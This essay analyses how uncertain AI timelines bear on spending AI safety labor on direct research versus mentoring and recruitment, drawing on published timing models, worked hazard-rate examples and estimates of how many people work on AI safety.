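If the hazard rate *h* is 0.2, the project's value is about 1,185 hours, more than the 1,000 hours it used. If *h* is 0.4, the value is about 582 hours, and the mentors should have done their own research. The value equals the hours used when *h* is about 0.24.

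Other changes can reverse the verdict just as easily:

| Change to the project, with *h* = 0.2 | Hours returned for 1,000 used |
|---|---|
| No change | 1,185 |
| Her hours are worth 80 percent of a mentor's | 948 |
| Training takes two years instead of one | 878 |
| Attrition is 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 804 |
| Counterfactual share is 20 percent instead of 30 | 790 |

The counterfactual share is probably the hardest of these to know. At *h* = 0.2, the project needs a share of about 25 percent to break even. Few programs could distinguish 25 percent from 30, so a planner should not put much weight on a return of 1.2.

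A long expected wait makes the decision easier. At Ord's rate of 0.045, the same project returns nearly 2,900 hours and would stay well ahead under every change in the table. At a rate of 0.13, in the middle of the range that Greenblatt's odds imply, it returns about 1,660. Ord and Greenblatt could therefore disagree about whether a whole field should put building first and still both approve of this project, which uses labor better than growth at 20 percent a year does.

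The odds that Lifland and colleagues give for full white-collar automation before 2028 imply a rate of about 0.4 or more. If that automation is the relevant deadline, the project fails, though it might still pass if the mentors could find someone who needed only a month's help.

### The danger of calling everything an investment

In 2020, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that most of what longtermists call spending is really investment. Longtermists give great weight to how their actions affect the far future, and some had concluded that a patient donor should save her money and give it away later. Cotton-Barratt replied that a grant looks like spending to the donor, but that for the movement most grants are investments in research, career development, books, websites and community building, which people hope will later bring in more money, influence or committed people.

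He thought longtermism's resources had grown far faster than the stock market over the previous 20 years. He also guessed that by 2070 only a small part of the movement's resources would come from financial investments made since 2020.

This is a good reason not to treat saving money as the only way to prepare for the future, and it applies to labor as much as to grants. But it doesn't show that the next grant or hour of work is a good investment, because a small movement can grow quickly when a few early efforts go extremely well, even if most produce little. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the decision depends on how good the best remaining opportunities are, and he did not think his own judgment about this was very robust.

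An obvious objection is that people can justify almost any activity by calling it an investment, since it might inspire or teach someone and so bring benefits later. Cotton-Barratt thought pure spending was probably rare, because most activities also affect the culture around them. His example of pure spending was deliberately artificial. It involved giving money to the leading AI company to increase its lead, in the hope of making the race less competitive. But if nearly every activity is an investment, the label doesn't help in choosing between them.

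The same reasoning would make a cash gift to a poor household an investment. The family may buy an iron roof that saves it more each year than shares would have earned. The roof seller then buys tools, the toolmaker pays taxes, and after a few steps the money earns the same return as the economy as a whole. By then nobody is directing it toward the donor's aims. That may satisfy a donor who only wanted the family to be better off, but a donor who was trying to build up resources for a particular purpose has lost control of them.

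An investment in training can similarly be lost. If a student learns to run machine learning experiments and then takes a job making advertisements more effective, the training has benefited her and perhaps the economy, but it has produced no useful researcher-hours. The return that counts is the work that she and the people she later trains do on the risk.

A planner who wants to call a weekend retreat an investment should be able to estimate, at least roughly, how many hours it uses, how many extra hours of research it will lead to, when those will start and how quickly they will fade. If she cannot, she should count the retreat as spending, though it may still be worthwhile if people enjoy it or need the rest.

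Cotton-Barratt suggested that work on voting systems, education or political discourse might return ten times the original resources in 20 years. Under Ord's forecast, there is a little over a 40 percent chance that the deadline is more than 20 years away, so the expected return would be about four times the original resources. With a constant hazard rate of 0.13, the chance is only 7 percent and the expected return falls to 0.7 times. The tenfold figure is a guess, and it would be hard to check before most of the 20 years had passed.

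### Slow projects when the date is very uncertain

*Broad Timelines* largely defends work that takes years to produce results. Ord's examples include founding a research field or an organization, building a movement, doing foundational research, completing a PhD and training promising students in AI safety or governance. He writes that quicker options will beat most of these over the next three years, but that a few of these can do far better over a longer period.

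Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be her best option about half the time after she accounts for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than her second best. He concludes that people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that need five years or more.

He gives two examples from experience. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before writing the essay, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples show that slow projects can have very large returns. But both projects succeeded, and someone choosing a project today also needs to know how many similar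 attempts failed.

Wide uncertainty about *h* favors slow projects. Suppose the planner for the mentoring project thinks that *h* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.4. She might use the average, 0.225, and expect a return of about 1,070 hours, barely more than the 1,000 hours invested. But the project returns about 2,750 hours if the true rate is 0.05 and 582 if it is 0.4, for an average of about 1,670. The low rate raises the return much more than the high rate reduces it, because the project cannot lose more than the original 1,000 hours. A planner who relies on a single best guess will therefore tend to undervalue slow work.

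Greenblatt agrees that people should consider the whole range of dates, but thinks most of them should still concentrate on short timelines. He thinks an early arrival is more dangerous, and that people can aim their work at it more accurately because less will have changed by then. He also expects that work aimed at an early deadline will usually remain useful if the deadline turns out to be late, while work aimed at a late deadline will be less useful if the deadline comes early.

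The mentoring calculation leaves these points out because it gives an hour of research the same value whether the deadline comes in 2028 or 2050. If an hour is worth three times as much when *h* is 0.4, perhaps because so few people will have prepared, the 1,000 hours of direct research count as 3,000 in that case and 1,000 in the other, for an average of 2,000. The project's 582 hours become about 1,750, and averaging that with its 2,750 hours in the other case gives 2,250. The project is still worth more than direct research, but by an eighth instead of two thirds.

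Ord's answer is to divide the work. He told Wiblin that the safety community and governments should make sure somebody prepares for each plausible date of AI's arrival, but that individuals need not hedge against all of them. A researcher who can finish a useful test of current AI systems this spring should do so. Another with a rare chance to build an institution over the next ten years should not give it up merely because AI might arrive first.

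## How timing models represent a stock of researchers and knowledge

The growth models in the last section include only people. A field also accumulates findings, trust and money, and the published models of when to act against existential risk differ in which of these they include. Since nobody can save labor itself, each model needs a stock of something else to connect this year's work to later years. The timing a model recommends depends heavily on what that stock is and how it grows and decays.

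### A running total of past work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared research aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with research aimed at AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Someone preparing for early AI would look for solutions immediately, perhaps by assuming a lot about what the first powerful systems will look like. Someone preparing for late AI might encourage students to enter the field, which could take decades to produce results.

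An extra unit of work is worth the chance that the problem arises, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it. Nobody knows how hard either problem is, and one might take 50 researcher-years or 50,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects each doubling of the total work to add about the same chance of success. An extra researcher-year then adds about ten times as much when the total is 100 researcher-years as when it is 1,000.

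Cotton-Barratt built two models on this assumption. In the one without growth, work done today has no effect on how much anybody does later. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives in a given period, *n* the relevance of today's work to the problem people will then face, and *W* the total work they will have done by that time. The value of work on early AI, as a multiple of the value of work on late AI, is

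*p*(early)/*p*(late) × *n*(early)/*n*(late) × *W*(late)/*W*(early).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed these ratios. Their median guesses were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that today's work on early AI was 1.5 times as relevant as today's work on late AI, and that late AI would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so the next hour of work is better spent on early AI.

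In the model with growth, today's work leads to more work later. The total grows exponentially at the field's own growth rate and none of it is lost, so raising it by 1 percent now leaves it 1 percent higher at every later date. Suppose people have done 1,000 researcher-years on late AI and will have done 50,000 by the time it arrives. Ten more researcher-years today would raise the final total by only ten in the model without growth, but by 1 percent, or 500 researcher-years, in the model with growth.

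Because equal percentages add equal chances of success, a 1 percent boost is worth the same whether the deadline comes in 2040 or 2080. The final totals drop out of the formula, along with *n*, and only the work done so far, *W*₀, remains:

*p*(early)/*p*(late) × *W*₀(late)/*W*₀(early).

The median guess for the second ratio was 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

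The same people's forecasts give answers that differ by a factor of five, depending on whether the model assumes that work leads to more work. Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The growth model assumes that attention to a problem comes mostly from earlier attention and that growth never levels off before the deadline. Both assumptions favor work on late AI. Cotton-Barratt concluded that such work is useful mainly because it attracts more work, and that people doing it should plan accordingly.

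The inputs are very uncertain too. Guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. In the model without growth, combining everybody's lowest answers gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

They also date from 2015, when early AI seemed unlikely. Ord's 2026 forecast, with a steady hazard rate after 2038, gives transformative AI about a 57 percent chance of arriving in the next 20 years and a 26 percent chance in the 50 years after that. The ratio of these chances is 2.2, ten times the old median. If nothing else had changed, early AI would come out ahead in both models, by factors of 33 and 6.6. But people have done a lot of work since 2015, much of it on systems like today's. If they have done three times as much on early AI as on late AI, the growth model gives a factor of about 0.7, which puts late AI slightly ahead again.

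### A workforce that loses people

Cotton-Barratt's running total never shrinks, although researchers retire and change jobs. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) accounts for such departures by representing a social movement that constantly loses members. Sempere and Trammell had in mind effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

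The movement has a stock of labor and a stock of capital. Unspent capital earns interest, while labor shrinks at a rate *d* as people die or drift away. The movement can replace them by recruiting, which takes money and existing members' time. It can also put money and time into direct work, or have members take well-paid jobs and donate their earnings. *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, an unfinished draft by Sempere (2021), allows for ideas that spread by themselves, so that labor might grow without any recruiting. According to a note in the draft, Trammell strongly suspected that losses were much larger.

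In the final version, a patient movement's total labor approaches a constant size, and the shares of members who recruit and who do direct work also settle down. The movement's money accumulates without limit, and its spending on both activities keeps growing.

A movement is patient if

*δ* < *r* − *γη*,

where *r* is the return on capital, *γ* is the yearly growth in labor productivity, and *η* measures how quickly extra direct work loses value. The discount rate *δ* includes the yearly chance of existential catastrophe, of losing the money, and of the movement's values changing. A planner who cares only about work done before a deadline should include the hazard rate in it as well.

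The condition for patience is then hard to meet. If the movement earns 6.6 percent on shares, productivity grows 1 percent a year, and *η* is 1 (each doubling of direct work adds the same value), the movement is patient if *δ* is below 5.6 percent. Ord's hazard rate of 4.4 percent is low enough if there are few other risks, but it would be too high with a 5 percent return. Greenblatt's 12 to 14 percent is too high in both cases, so a planner who shares his forecast cannot rely on these long-run results.

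Sempere explained why the workforce levels off with a simplified equation. Each year the movement gains recruits and loses a fixed proportion of its members:

d*L*/d*t* = *f*(*aL*, *bK*) − *dL*.

Here *aL* is the labor that goes into recruiting, *bK* is the money, and *f* is the number of recruits they produce. In Sempere's example, *f* is the logarithm of 1/(1/*aL* + 1/*bK*). With unlimited money, 1/*bK* disappears and *f* becomes log(*aL*). If every member recruits and nobody does anything else, the equation is

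d*L*/d*t* = log *L* − *dL*.

Suppose *L* counts people in hundreds and 10 percent leave each year.

| Members | Recruits per year | Leavers per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 230 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 200 |
| 3,600 | 358 | 360 |
| 5,000 | 391 | 500 |

The movement settles just below 3,600 people because losses rise in proportion to its size but recruitment does not. This limit follows from how hard it is to recruit, whereas the planner's field in the last section stopped at 5,000 because the example set a cap.

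A different recruitment function removes the limit. If *f* is the square root of *aL* × *bK*, recruits and leavers balance at *L* = *abK*/*d*², so doubling the recruiting budget doubles the size at which the movement settles, and the movement can grow as long as the budget does. Sempere also considered the case where every recruiter can always bring in one more person each year, which gives the exponential growth of the simpler models. He thought a logarithmic limit was plausible for large groups, but said that historical case studies could overturn it.

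### Spending nearly everything on recruitment

Sempere and Trammell found that spending on recruitment and on direct work both grow exponentially, but almost always at different rates. Eventually nearly all the money goes to whichever grows faster. If recruitment grows faster, they call the movement "Ponzi-esque," after the fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money.

A fixed share of the movement's members keeps doing direct work, although the name suggests that the movement only recruits. But people have become so scarce relative to money that spending on recruitment is the best way to get one more person doing direct work. A field with a billion dollars and 50 researchers might be in this position, since it could hardly equip each of them any better. If money can replace people in direct work, for instance by buying equipment, the movement ends up spending nearly all its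 money on direct work.

Both outcomes may take a very long time. Suppose a movement starts by dividing its money equally between recruitment and direct work, and then spending on recruitment grows 5 percent a year while spending on direct work grows 3 percent. Direct work's share of spending is still 28 percent after 50 years and takes two centuries to fall to 2 percent. Ord gives only a one in ten chance that the deadline is at least a century away.

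Trammell changed his mind about earning money to donate because of the model. In 2020 he had argued that the balance between a movement's money and its people would fluctuate, so someone who earned money to donate could invest it until money was scarce again. If capital keeps growing and labor levels off, money may never become scarce again. He and Sempere concluded that working directly had plausibly become more valuable relative to earning money for others to spend, though someone with an unusual talent for making money might be an exception.

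Michael Dickens, who had already built his own timing model, objected that capital decays too. Donors lose interest and charities change their aims, so he saw no obvious reason why money would be lost more slowly than people. He suspected that capital would level off along with labor if the model included this decay, though he had not derived the result. But he thought money might last longer in practice, because the most committed members control a disproportionate share of it.

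Trammell replied that losses of capital reduce its rate of return. If the money earns 6.6 percent a year and 1.5 percent of it is lost, the effective return is 5.1 percent, and the form of the solution doesn't change. He accepted that a lower return makes it more plausible that the movement counts as impatient.

That concession matters because at 5.1 percent the threshold for patience falls from 5.6 to 4.1 percent, just below Ord's hazard rate. Trammell is right about the mathematics, but a fairly small loss of donors can take a movement outside the conditions for the main result.

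Another reader, Daniel Eth, suggested that direct work also attracts members, because people like to join a movement that achieves things. Sempere thought this would raise the value of direct work relative to everything else. It would also make research harder to distinguish from capacity building, as does Ord's argument that some early research is justified by the support it wins.

Sempere and Trammell's model has no stock of knowledge. They say they left out research that makes later work more efficient and treated all members as alike. In the model, a movement that has studied a problem for 30 years therefore has no advantage over a new one with the same people and money.

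### Researchers and findings in a single stock

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) puts knowledge and the people who have it in the same stock. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human can. In the model, a single funder spends some of her money each year on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The stock of research contains technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers, and safe AI models that the funder's side controls. The stocks of research and influence together determine the chance that AGI goes well.

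The research stock, *R*, changes at the rate

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 × *R*^*α* − 0.03*R*,

where *x* is spending on research. The exponent 0.3 means that doubling the budget adds only 23 percent to the year's new research. The last term is decay of 3 percent a year, which gives the stock a half-life of 23 years. Cook, who supplied the estimates, put the decay rate between 1 and 20 percent with 90 percent confidence, so the half-life could be anything from 3.5 to 69 years.

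With *α* at zero and spending constant, the stock levels off when a year's decay equals a year's additions. It levels off at 33 years' worth of additions if the decay rate is 3 percent, but at only five if the rate is 20 percent. A funder who believes the higher rate has much less reason to pay for research long before the deadline.

As one guide to the decay rate, Cook guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. That implies decay of 4.3 to 16 percent a year over the 28 years. The paper's calculation spreads the loss over 38 years, which understates the rate. At 3 percent a year, 43 percent of the research would survive to 2050, more than the top of Cook's range. A 3 percent rate could still be right for the stock as a whole, since some safety research does not depend on particular language models,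 but the guess about language models does not support it.

A single decay rate also doesn't distinguish between losing people and losing findings. Suppose half the stock is people, who leave at 10 percent a year, and half is findings, which decay at 1 percent. After 30 years the field has 74 percent of its findings but only 5 percent of its people, so hardly anyone is left who can use the findings. In Cook and Corlouer's model, this field is as well prepared as one with the same total stock but a more useful mix of people and findings.

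The exponent *α* determines whether existing research makes new research easier or harder. It could be positive because an established field attracts better people or has found more questions they can work on separately. It could be negative because newcomers have more to learn, or because progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Cook saw good arguments on both sides and set *α* to zero, with a range from −1.5 to 1.

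At zero, however, researchers do not compound at all. A person the funder trained in 2022 remains in the stock and counts toward preparedness in 2030, but she does not help produce research or train anyone in between. New research in any year depends entirely on that year's spending. Cook later remarked that the model "does not model labor" and instead has stocks of money, research and influence, with skilled people counted as part of research.

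Influence fades much faster, at 25 percent a year, a half-life of 2.8 years. The funder may have good relations with one company and then find that another has taken the lead. Money, by contrast, grows at 20 percent a year at first, and the rate gradually falls to 8.5 percent.

Cook based the 20 percent on the growth of effective altruism's funds to about $32 billion in October 2022. More than half of that was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the following month, bearing out Dickens's objection that capital can disappear.

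With these inputs, Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35 percent if AGI was likely by 2030 and hard to make safe. They estimated that funders were spending 3 percent at most. A later test that drew most of the inputs at random favored a steadier 4 to 6 percent.

Trammell thought the approach was largely on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget and whose choices don't affect what AI developers do. A funder with only part of the budget has to consider how other donors will respond, since they may spend less on training if she spends more. The problem then becomes a game between funders, which is much harder to solve, and Trammell's simpler models of that game had led him to different conclusions. Cook replied that people working on AI risk have similar enough goals that treating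 them as one big funder is a fair approximation.

Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the numerical results unreliable. His main example concerned the "fire alarm," an optional last period in which the funder knows that AGI is close. Cook expected money to buy very little research in that period, because only a few skilled people would have access to the necessary systems. He therefore lowered the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05, so that doubling the budget would buy only 3.5 percent more research.

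But the effect of a smaller exponent depends on the units. If a budget of $500 million is measured in millions, 500^0.3 is 6.5 and 500^0.05 is 1.4, so the change reduces research as Cook intended. If it is measured in billions, 0.5^0.3 is 0.81 and 0.5^0.05 is 0.97, so the same money buys more research during the alarm than before it. Cook answered that the main results had no spending after an alarm and that he had measured money in millions. This mistake therefore doesn't affect those results. But Trammell had only skimmed the paper, and he advised anyone who wanted to use its numbers to check the details first.

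Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was probably its treatment of research by outsiders. If universities or companies would produce much of the same knowledge anyway, the funder's stock matters less than it seems to.

### Treating people as money that can be spent

Cook and Corlouer's alternate model is closer to the choice between capacity building and direct research. The planner has a stock of "things that grow," including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. She can use up part of this stock on work that helps immediately but whose benefits soon fade, such as applying safety ideas to current systems or asking a policymaker for a favor.

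The first stock starts out growing at 40 percent a year and slows toward 20. Ten years of growth would multiply it by 29 at the higher rate and by 6 at the lower one. Direct work decays at a rate of 0.5 a year, which leaves 61 percent of it after one year and 37 percent after two. When capacity grows this fast and direct work decays this quickly, the planner should keep most of her capacity until the end. At first, she spends up to about 3 percent of it a year if her median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5 to 10 percent if it is 2030.

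She even delays her greatest effort until after the most likely year for AGI to arrive. One reader found this so strange that he wondered whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that she waits because capacity is still growing faster than the chance of arrival is falling. If capacity grows 20 percent in a year and the chance that AGI arrives in the following year drops by 5 percent, waiting is still better. In the constant-hazard model, research is postponed forever for much the same reason.

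The result also depends on a forecast that gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer say that a higher probability in those years would inevitably mean spending more at the start. Anyone who accepts the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues would have to use a higher probability.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, Michael Dickens (2021) started with money and reached a similar model of labor. In his model, a group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will be enough. With a median AGI date of 2050, they should spend at most about 3 percent of their capital a year.

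A reader asked what would happen if labor were the scarce resource. Dickens first answered that nobody can save labor, except by turning it into money and back. After more discussion, he saw that capacity building could take the place of investment. The planner spends some labor on research and the rest on bringing in more people. The model stays the same, but with different numbers.

He tried an example in which the field has 1 percent of the labor it needs, capacity building returns 20 percent a year, and the median date is again 2050. The best plan in the model was to do nothing but capacity building until 2050 and then put about 30 percent of each decade's labor into research. The small starting point helps explain the delay, because a field growing at 20 percent a year takes 25 years to become a hundred times larger, so it would not have had the labor it needed until 2046.

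The substitution represents the basic choice correctly, because the planner must compare *g* with *h* + *d* before giving up research now for more labor later.

But unlike spent money, a researcher who works this year is still there next year, as Dickens himself noticed. Suppose a field has 100 people, grows at 20 percent a year if all of them do capacity building, and assigns ten of them to research for a year. If the model treats those ten like spent money, the remaining 90 grow to 108. In reality the ten are still in the field, so it has 118 people. It would have had 120 if nobody had done research, so the year of research leaves the field two people smaller, not twelve.

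Cook and Corlouer's alternate model contains the same exaggeration when "things that grow" means people or skills. The model fits trust better, because a policymaker who has just done someone a large favor may not do another.

Dickens corrected his example by letting people who had done research return to the stock, less 3 percent a year for those who quit or retired, though he said he wasn't sure he had modeled this correctly. The correction did not change the model's advice for the first three decades. The model works in ten-year steps, and at 20 percent growth a year, 100 people become 619 in a decade. If 30 of the 100 do research for the whole decade, the field ends up with 433 people in the original version and 455 in the corrected one. The returning researchers add little compared with that growth, but they would matter much more in a field that grows slowly or plans year by year.

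### Mentors, lags and saturation

Even the corrected version assumes that labor grows as money does. An investment can grow without further work from the investor, but a field grows only if people who already know the subject teach those who don't, and the teachers' time is also the most valuable for research. If 100 experienced researchers spend a year training 20 newcomers who are each half as productive as they are, the field grows by 20 percent in people but only 10 percent in ability. A planner who uses 20 percent as the rate of return in Dickens's model would overestimate the return by a factor of two.

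Newcomers also can't teach immediately. Suppose each one has to work for three years after training before she can train others. If every 100 experienced people still train 20 newcomers a year, the field's growth rate falls from 20 percent to about 13.6 percent. The hundredfold increase in Dickens's example then takes about 35 years instead of 25. It would finish in 2056, six years after the median deadline, even though each mentor is as productive as before.

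Invested money starts earning interest immediately, whereas a new organization may take years to produce anything. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for donating earlier partly for this reason. A new group has to work out what to do, find out whether anyone wants it, build trust among its staff, and become credible to outsiders. A large donation just before the deadline would come too late for the group to do all this. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the research organization Forethought likewise expects that on a short timeline the safety community will be fairly rich but probably unable to spend most of its resources well before AI takes over AI research.

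The payback lag could be added to a money model as a delay before interest begins, and the mentors' time as a higher price for each recruit. Saturation is harder to add because each recruit leaves one fewer person to find, whereas a small investor's success does not noticeably lower the return on her next thousand dollars. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt considers it obvious that movement building cannot always be better than direct work. The paper's model tracks how many people have heard of a movement and how favorably they regard it, since a movement can only grow while there are people left to inform or persuade.

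Suppose a field starts with 1,000 people and only 20,000 could ever do the work. At first it grows at 20 percent a year, but the rate falls in proportion to the share of suitable people who have already joined. After 25 years it has about 16,700 members, compared with the 95,000 it would have had with steady growth. If solving the problem takes 100,000 researchers, recruiting cannot supply them, and the planner has to make the existing researchers more productive.

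The comparison between researchers and money can fail badly over a long period. In Dickens's corrected model, if AGI has not arrived by 2080, the best plan is to return permanently to almost pure capacity building. That may be sound for an endowment, but a field that had 1,000 researchers in 2021 and followed the plan would have about 19 million by 2080.

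## Recruitment as a return on labor

An hour spent persuading someone to work on an existential risk can lead that person to work on it 1,800 hours a year for many years. Ord suggested on this basis that one early hour of movement building might produce a hundred later ones. To estimate her own return, a recruiter has to multiply the newcomer's hours by the share that would not have been worked without her and by the newcomer's skill relative to her own. She also has to allow for the chance that the newcomer leaves or the deadline arrives before those hours are worked.

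Suppose that a tenth of the people who join after talking to her would not have joined otherwise, and that a newcomer's hour is worth half of hers. With a hazard rate of 0.045 and attrition of 0.1, a newcomer does research for 6.9 years on average, or about 12,400 hours. Multiplying by 0.1 and 0.5 gives the equivalent of 620 of her own hours for each person who joins. If she spends six hours on each of them, recruiting returns about a hundred hours for every hour she spends. It breaks even at 620 hours per person, about four months of full-time work, or at 180 hours if the hazard rate is 0.4.

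These figures assume that the newcomer starts research immediately. If she is a student who needs three more years, the break-even points fall to about 400 and 40 hours. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, and would therefore already give less priority to the early stages of recruiting. Another reader disagreed, arguing that newcomers can use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge and do not need five years of research experience to be useful.

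The counterfactual share can affect the result even more than the date does. BlueDot Impact has reached more than 7,000 people with its AI safety courses since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026). 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10 percent more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers.

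BlueDot has a staff of seven, so five years of its work takes 35 staff-years. One hundred careers of 6.9 years at half skill add up to about 345 researcher-years, a return of about ten to one. If the courses raised each person's chance of joining by only 1 percent instead of 10, the return would be about one to one, before counting the time of outside course facilitators. The 10 percent figure is an illustration from a review that recommends this kind of work, and nobody has measured it.

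### Recruits who would have come later anyway

Matt Wage (2012) argued that resources for improving the world are vastly more valuable if people have them sooner, which he called the haste consideration. He compared two lives. In one, a woman does nothing altruistic for two years and then does as much good as she can for the rest of her life. In the other, she spends the two years persuading someone at least as effective as herself, who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, and does nothing altruistic afterwards. The recruit does at least as much good as she would have done in the first life, so her next two years can be worth as much as all the years that follow.

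One could object that in the first life she might later recruit ten people. Wage replied that the recruit would then do something at least as good, since he had assumed that the recruit was at least as effective. This reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on its assumptions. Wage thought most people could find such a recruit in less than two years if they were strategic, but he offered no data.

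Wage also compared recruiting with doing nothing, but a planner can use the same two years for research. If the deadline is *T* years away and the recruit starts after two years, recruiting yields *T* − 2 years of research and direct work yields two. Recruiting is better if *T* is more than four. If the recruit is half as skilled and had a 50 percent chance of joining anyway, *T* must be more than ten.

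Many recruits would have entered the field anyway, but later. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance, said that being around people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety "sped me up" by perhaps six months. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected Brewer's account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

Suppose outreach brings a researcher into the field in 2027 instead of 2029, and she stays until a deadline in 2038. The outreach adds two years of work, or 3,600 hours. If she would never have joined otherwise, it adds all eleven years, or 19,800 hours.

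If the deadline is uncertain and people leave, the gain from an early arrival is smaller. A researcher who starts now supplies 1/(*h* + *d*) years of work on average. If she started two years later and stayed just as long, she would supply *e*^(−2*h*) times as much, because the deadline might come before she started. Recruiting her two years sooner therefore gains a fraction 1 − *e*^(−2*h*) of what a wholly new recruit adds. This fraction equals the chance that the deadline arrives within those two years.

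| Hazard rate, with attrition of 0.1 | Hours from a new recruit | Hours from bringing someone in two years sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 12,400 | 1,070 |
| 0.13 | 7,800 | 1,790 |
| 0.4 | 3,600 | 1,980 |

With Ord's hazard rate, a planner should be willing to spend about twelve times as long recruiting someone who would never otherwise have joined the field as speeding up someone who would have joined in two years. At a rate of 0.4, she should spend less than twice as long. People already on their way into the field are also less likely to drop out, which is another reason to speed them up. Ryan Kidd directs MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. He explained that MATS emphasizes acceleration over conversion because producing a researcher takes a long time and many people drop out along the way.

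### From exponential growth to saturation

An early recruit may bring in others, but recruiting slows as fewer suitable people are left to find, as it did for the field limited to 20,000 people in the last section. That field followed a logistic curve. Let *N* be the number of people in the field, *K* the most it could ever have and *r* its growth rate when it is still tiny. Then

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

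If the field starts with *N*₀ people, its size after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *K*/(1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1)*e*^(−*rt*)).

The table starts with 1,000 people and uses a limit of 10,000 and *r* = 0.2. Its last column shows how many extra people the field has at each date because of one additional recruit today.

| Years from now | Size without a limit | Size with a limit of 10,000 | Extra people from one recruit today, with the limit |
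|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2,720 | 2,320 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7,390 | 4,510 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 54,600 | 8,580 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 403,000 | 9,780 | 0.2 |

Without a limit, one recruit today leads to 55 extra people in 20 years. With the limit, the number peaks at just under three and then falls, because the field would have found most of those people anyway. Over all future years, the recruit is worth 50 years of work, 25 of them in the next 12 years.

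Cotton-Barratt's *How valuable is movement growth?* gives a quick way to calculate this total. If an extra recruit shifts the whole growth curve earlier, the gain is the time gained multiplied by the difference between the field's eventual and current size. The field in the table is growing by 180 people a year, so one recruit advances it by 1/180 of a year. Multiplying by the 9,000 people still to come gives 50 person-years. Once the field has 5,000 people, the same calculation gives only ten.

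In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people gains ten a day and will eventually reach 100,000, so one more member is worth about 25 years of work. That value would be less than three years if the movement stopped at 20,000, and about 2,500 years if it reached ten million. A recruiter who does not know how large her field can become therefore cannot estimate a recruit's value to within a factor of ten.

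The calculation also assumes that she finds new people at every stage of interest. If she only signs up people who were already about to join, she uses up a pool that somebody has to refill. Cotton-Barratt would divide the value of such recruits by as much as ten.

### Why money may not buy the same recruits later

*Movement building and investing to give later* argues that investing money now to pay for recruiting when the threat is closer may not work, because many people become open to longtermist ideas only through slow contact with others who hold them. In its model, each member makes a certain number of people receptive each year, and money can turn only receptive people into members, at a fixed cost per person.

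Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, and each member makes 0.2 people a year receptive to joining. If a donor pays to recruit these people every year, the new members make others receptive too, and the movement has about 6,200 members after ten years. If she waits ten years, the original members will have made 2,000 people receptive, and recruiting them all brings the movement to 3,000. She can't close the gap of 3,200 by spending more then, because no one else has been made receptive.

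Even in the essay's model, donors should often invest a large part of their money rather than spend it now. It is also unclear how many recruits need personal contact. In a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey, a quarter of the 329 respondents named a university group among the four main influences on their careers, but 11 percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research. His writing can reach people who have never met anyone in the field.

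### How many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on other work such as policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical research. He used Google and an AI research tool to find relevant organizations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

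Technical staff grew 21 percent a year, according to a curve fitted to the years since 2010. The two totals imply 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, but some of that increase may come from a more thorough search. McAleese also reported that non-technical staff grew about 30 percent a year, but he fitted a straight line to those numbers, and a straight line has no constant percentage rate.

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese's method counts people at AI safety organizations and misses many others, especially academics and Chinese groups. McAleese had listed ten people at the center, where the researcher would have counted 18 in technical work alone. The method also overcounts in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks.

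A newer count covers only the largest companies. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column.

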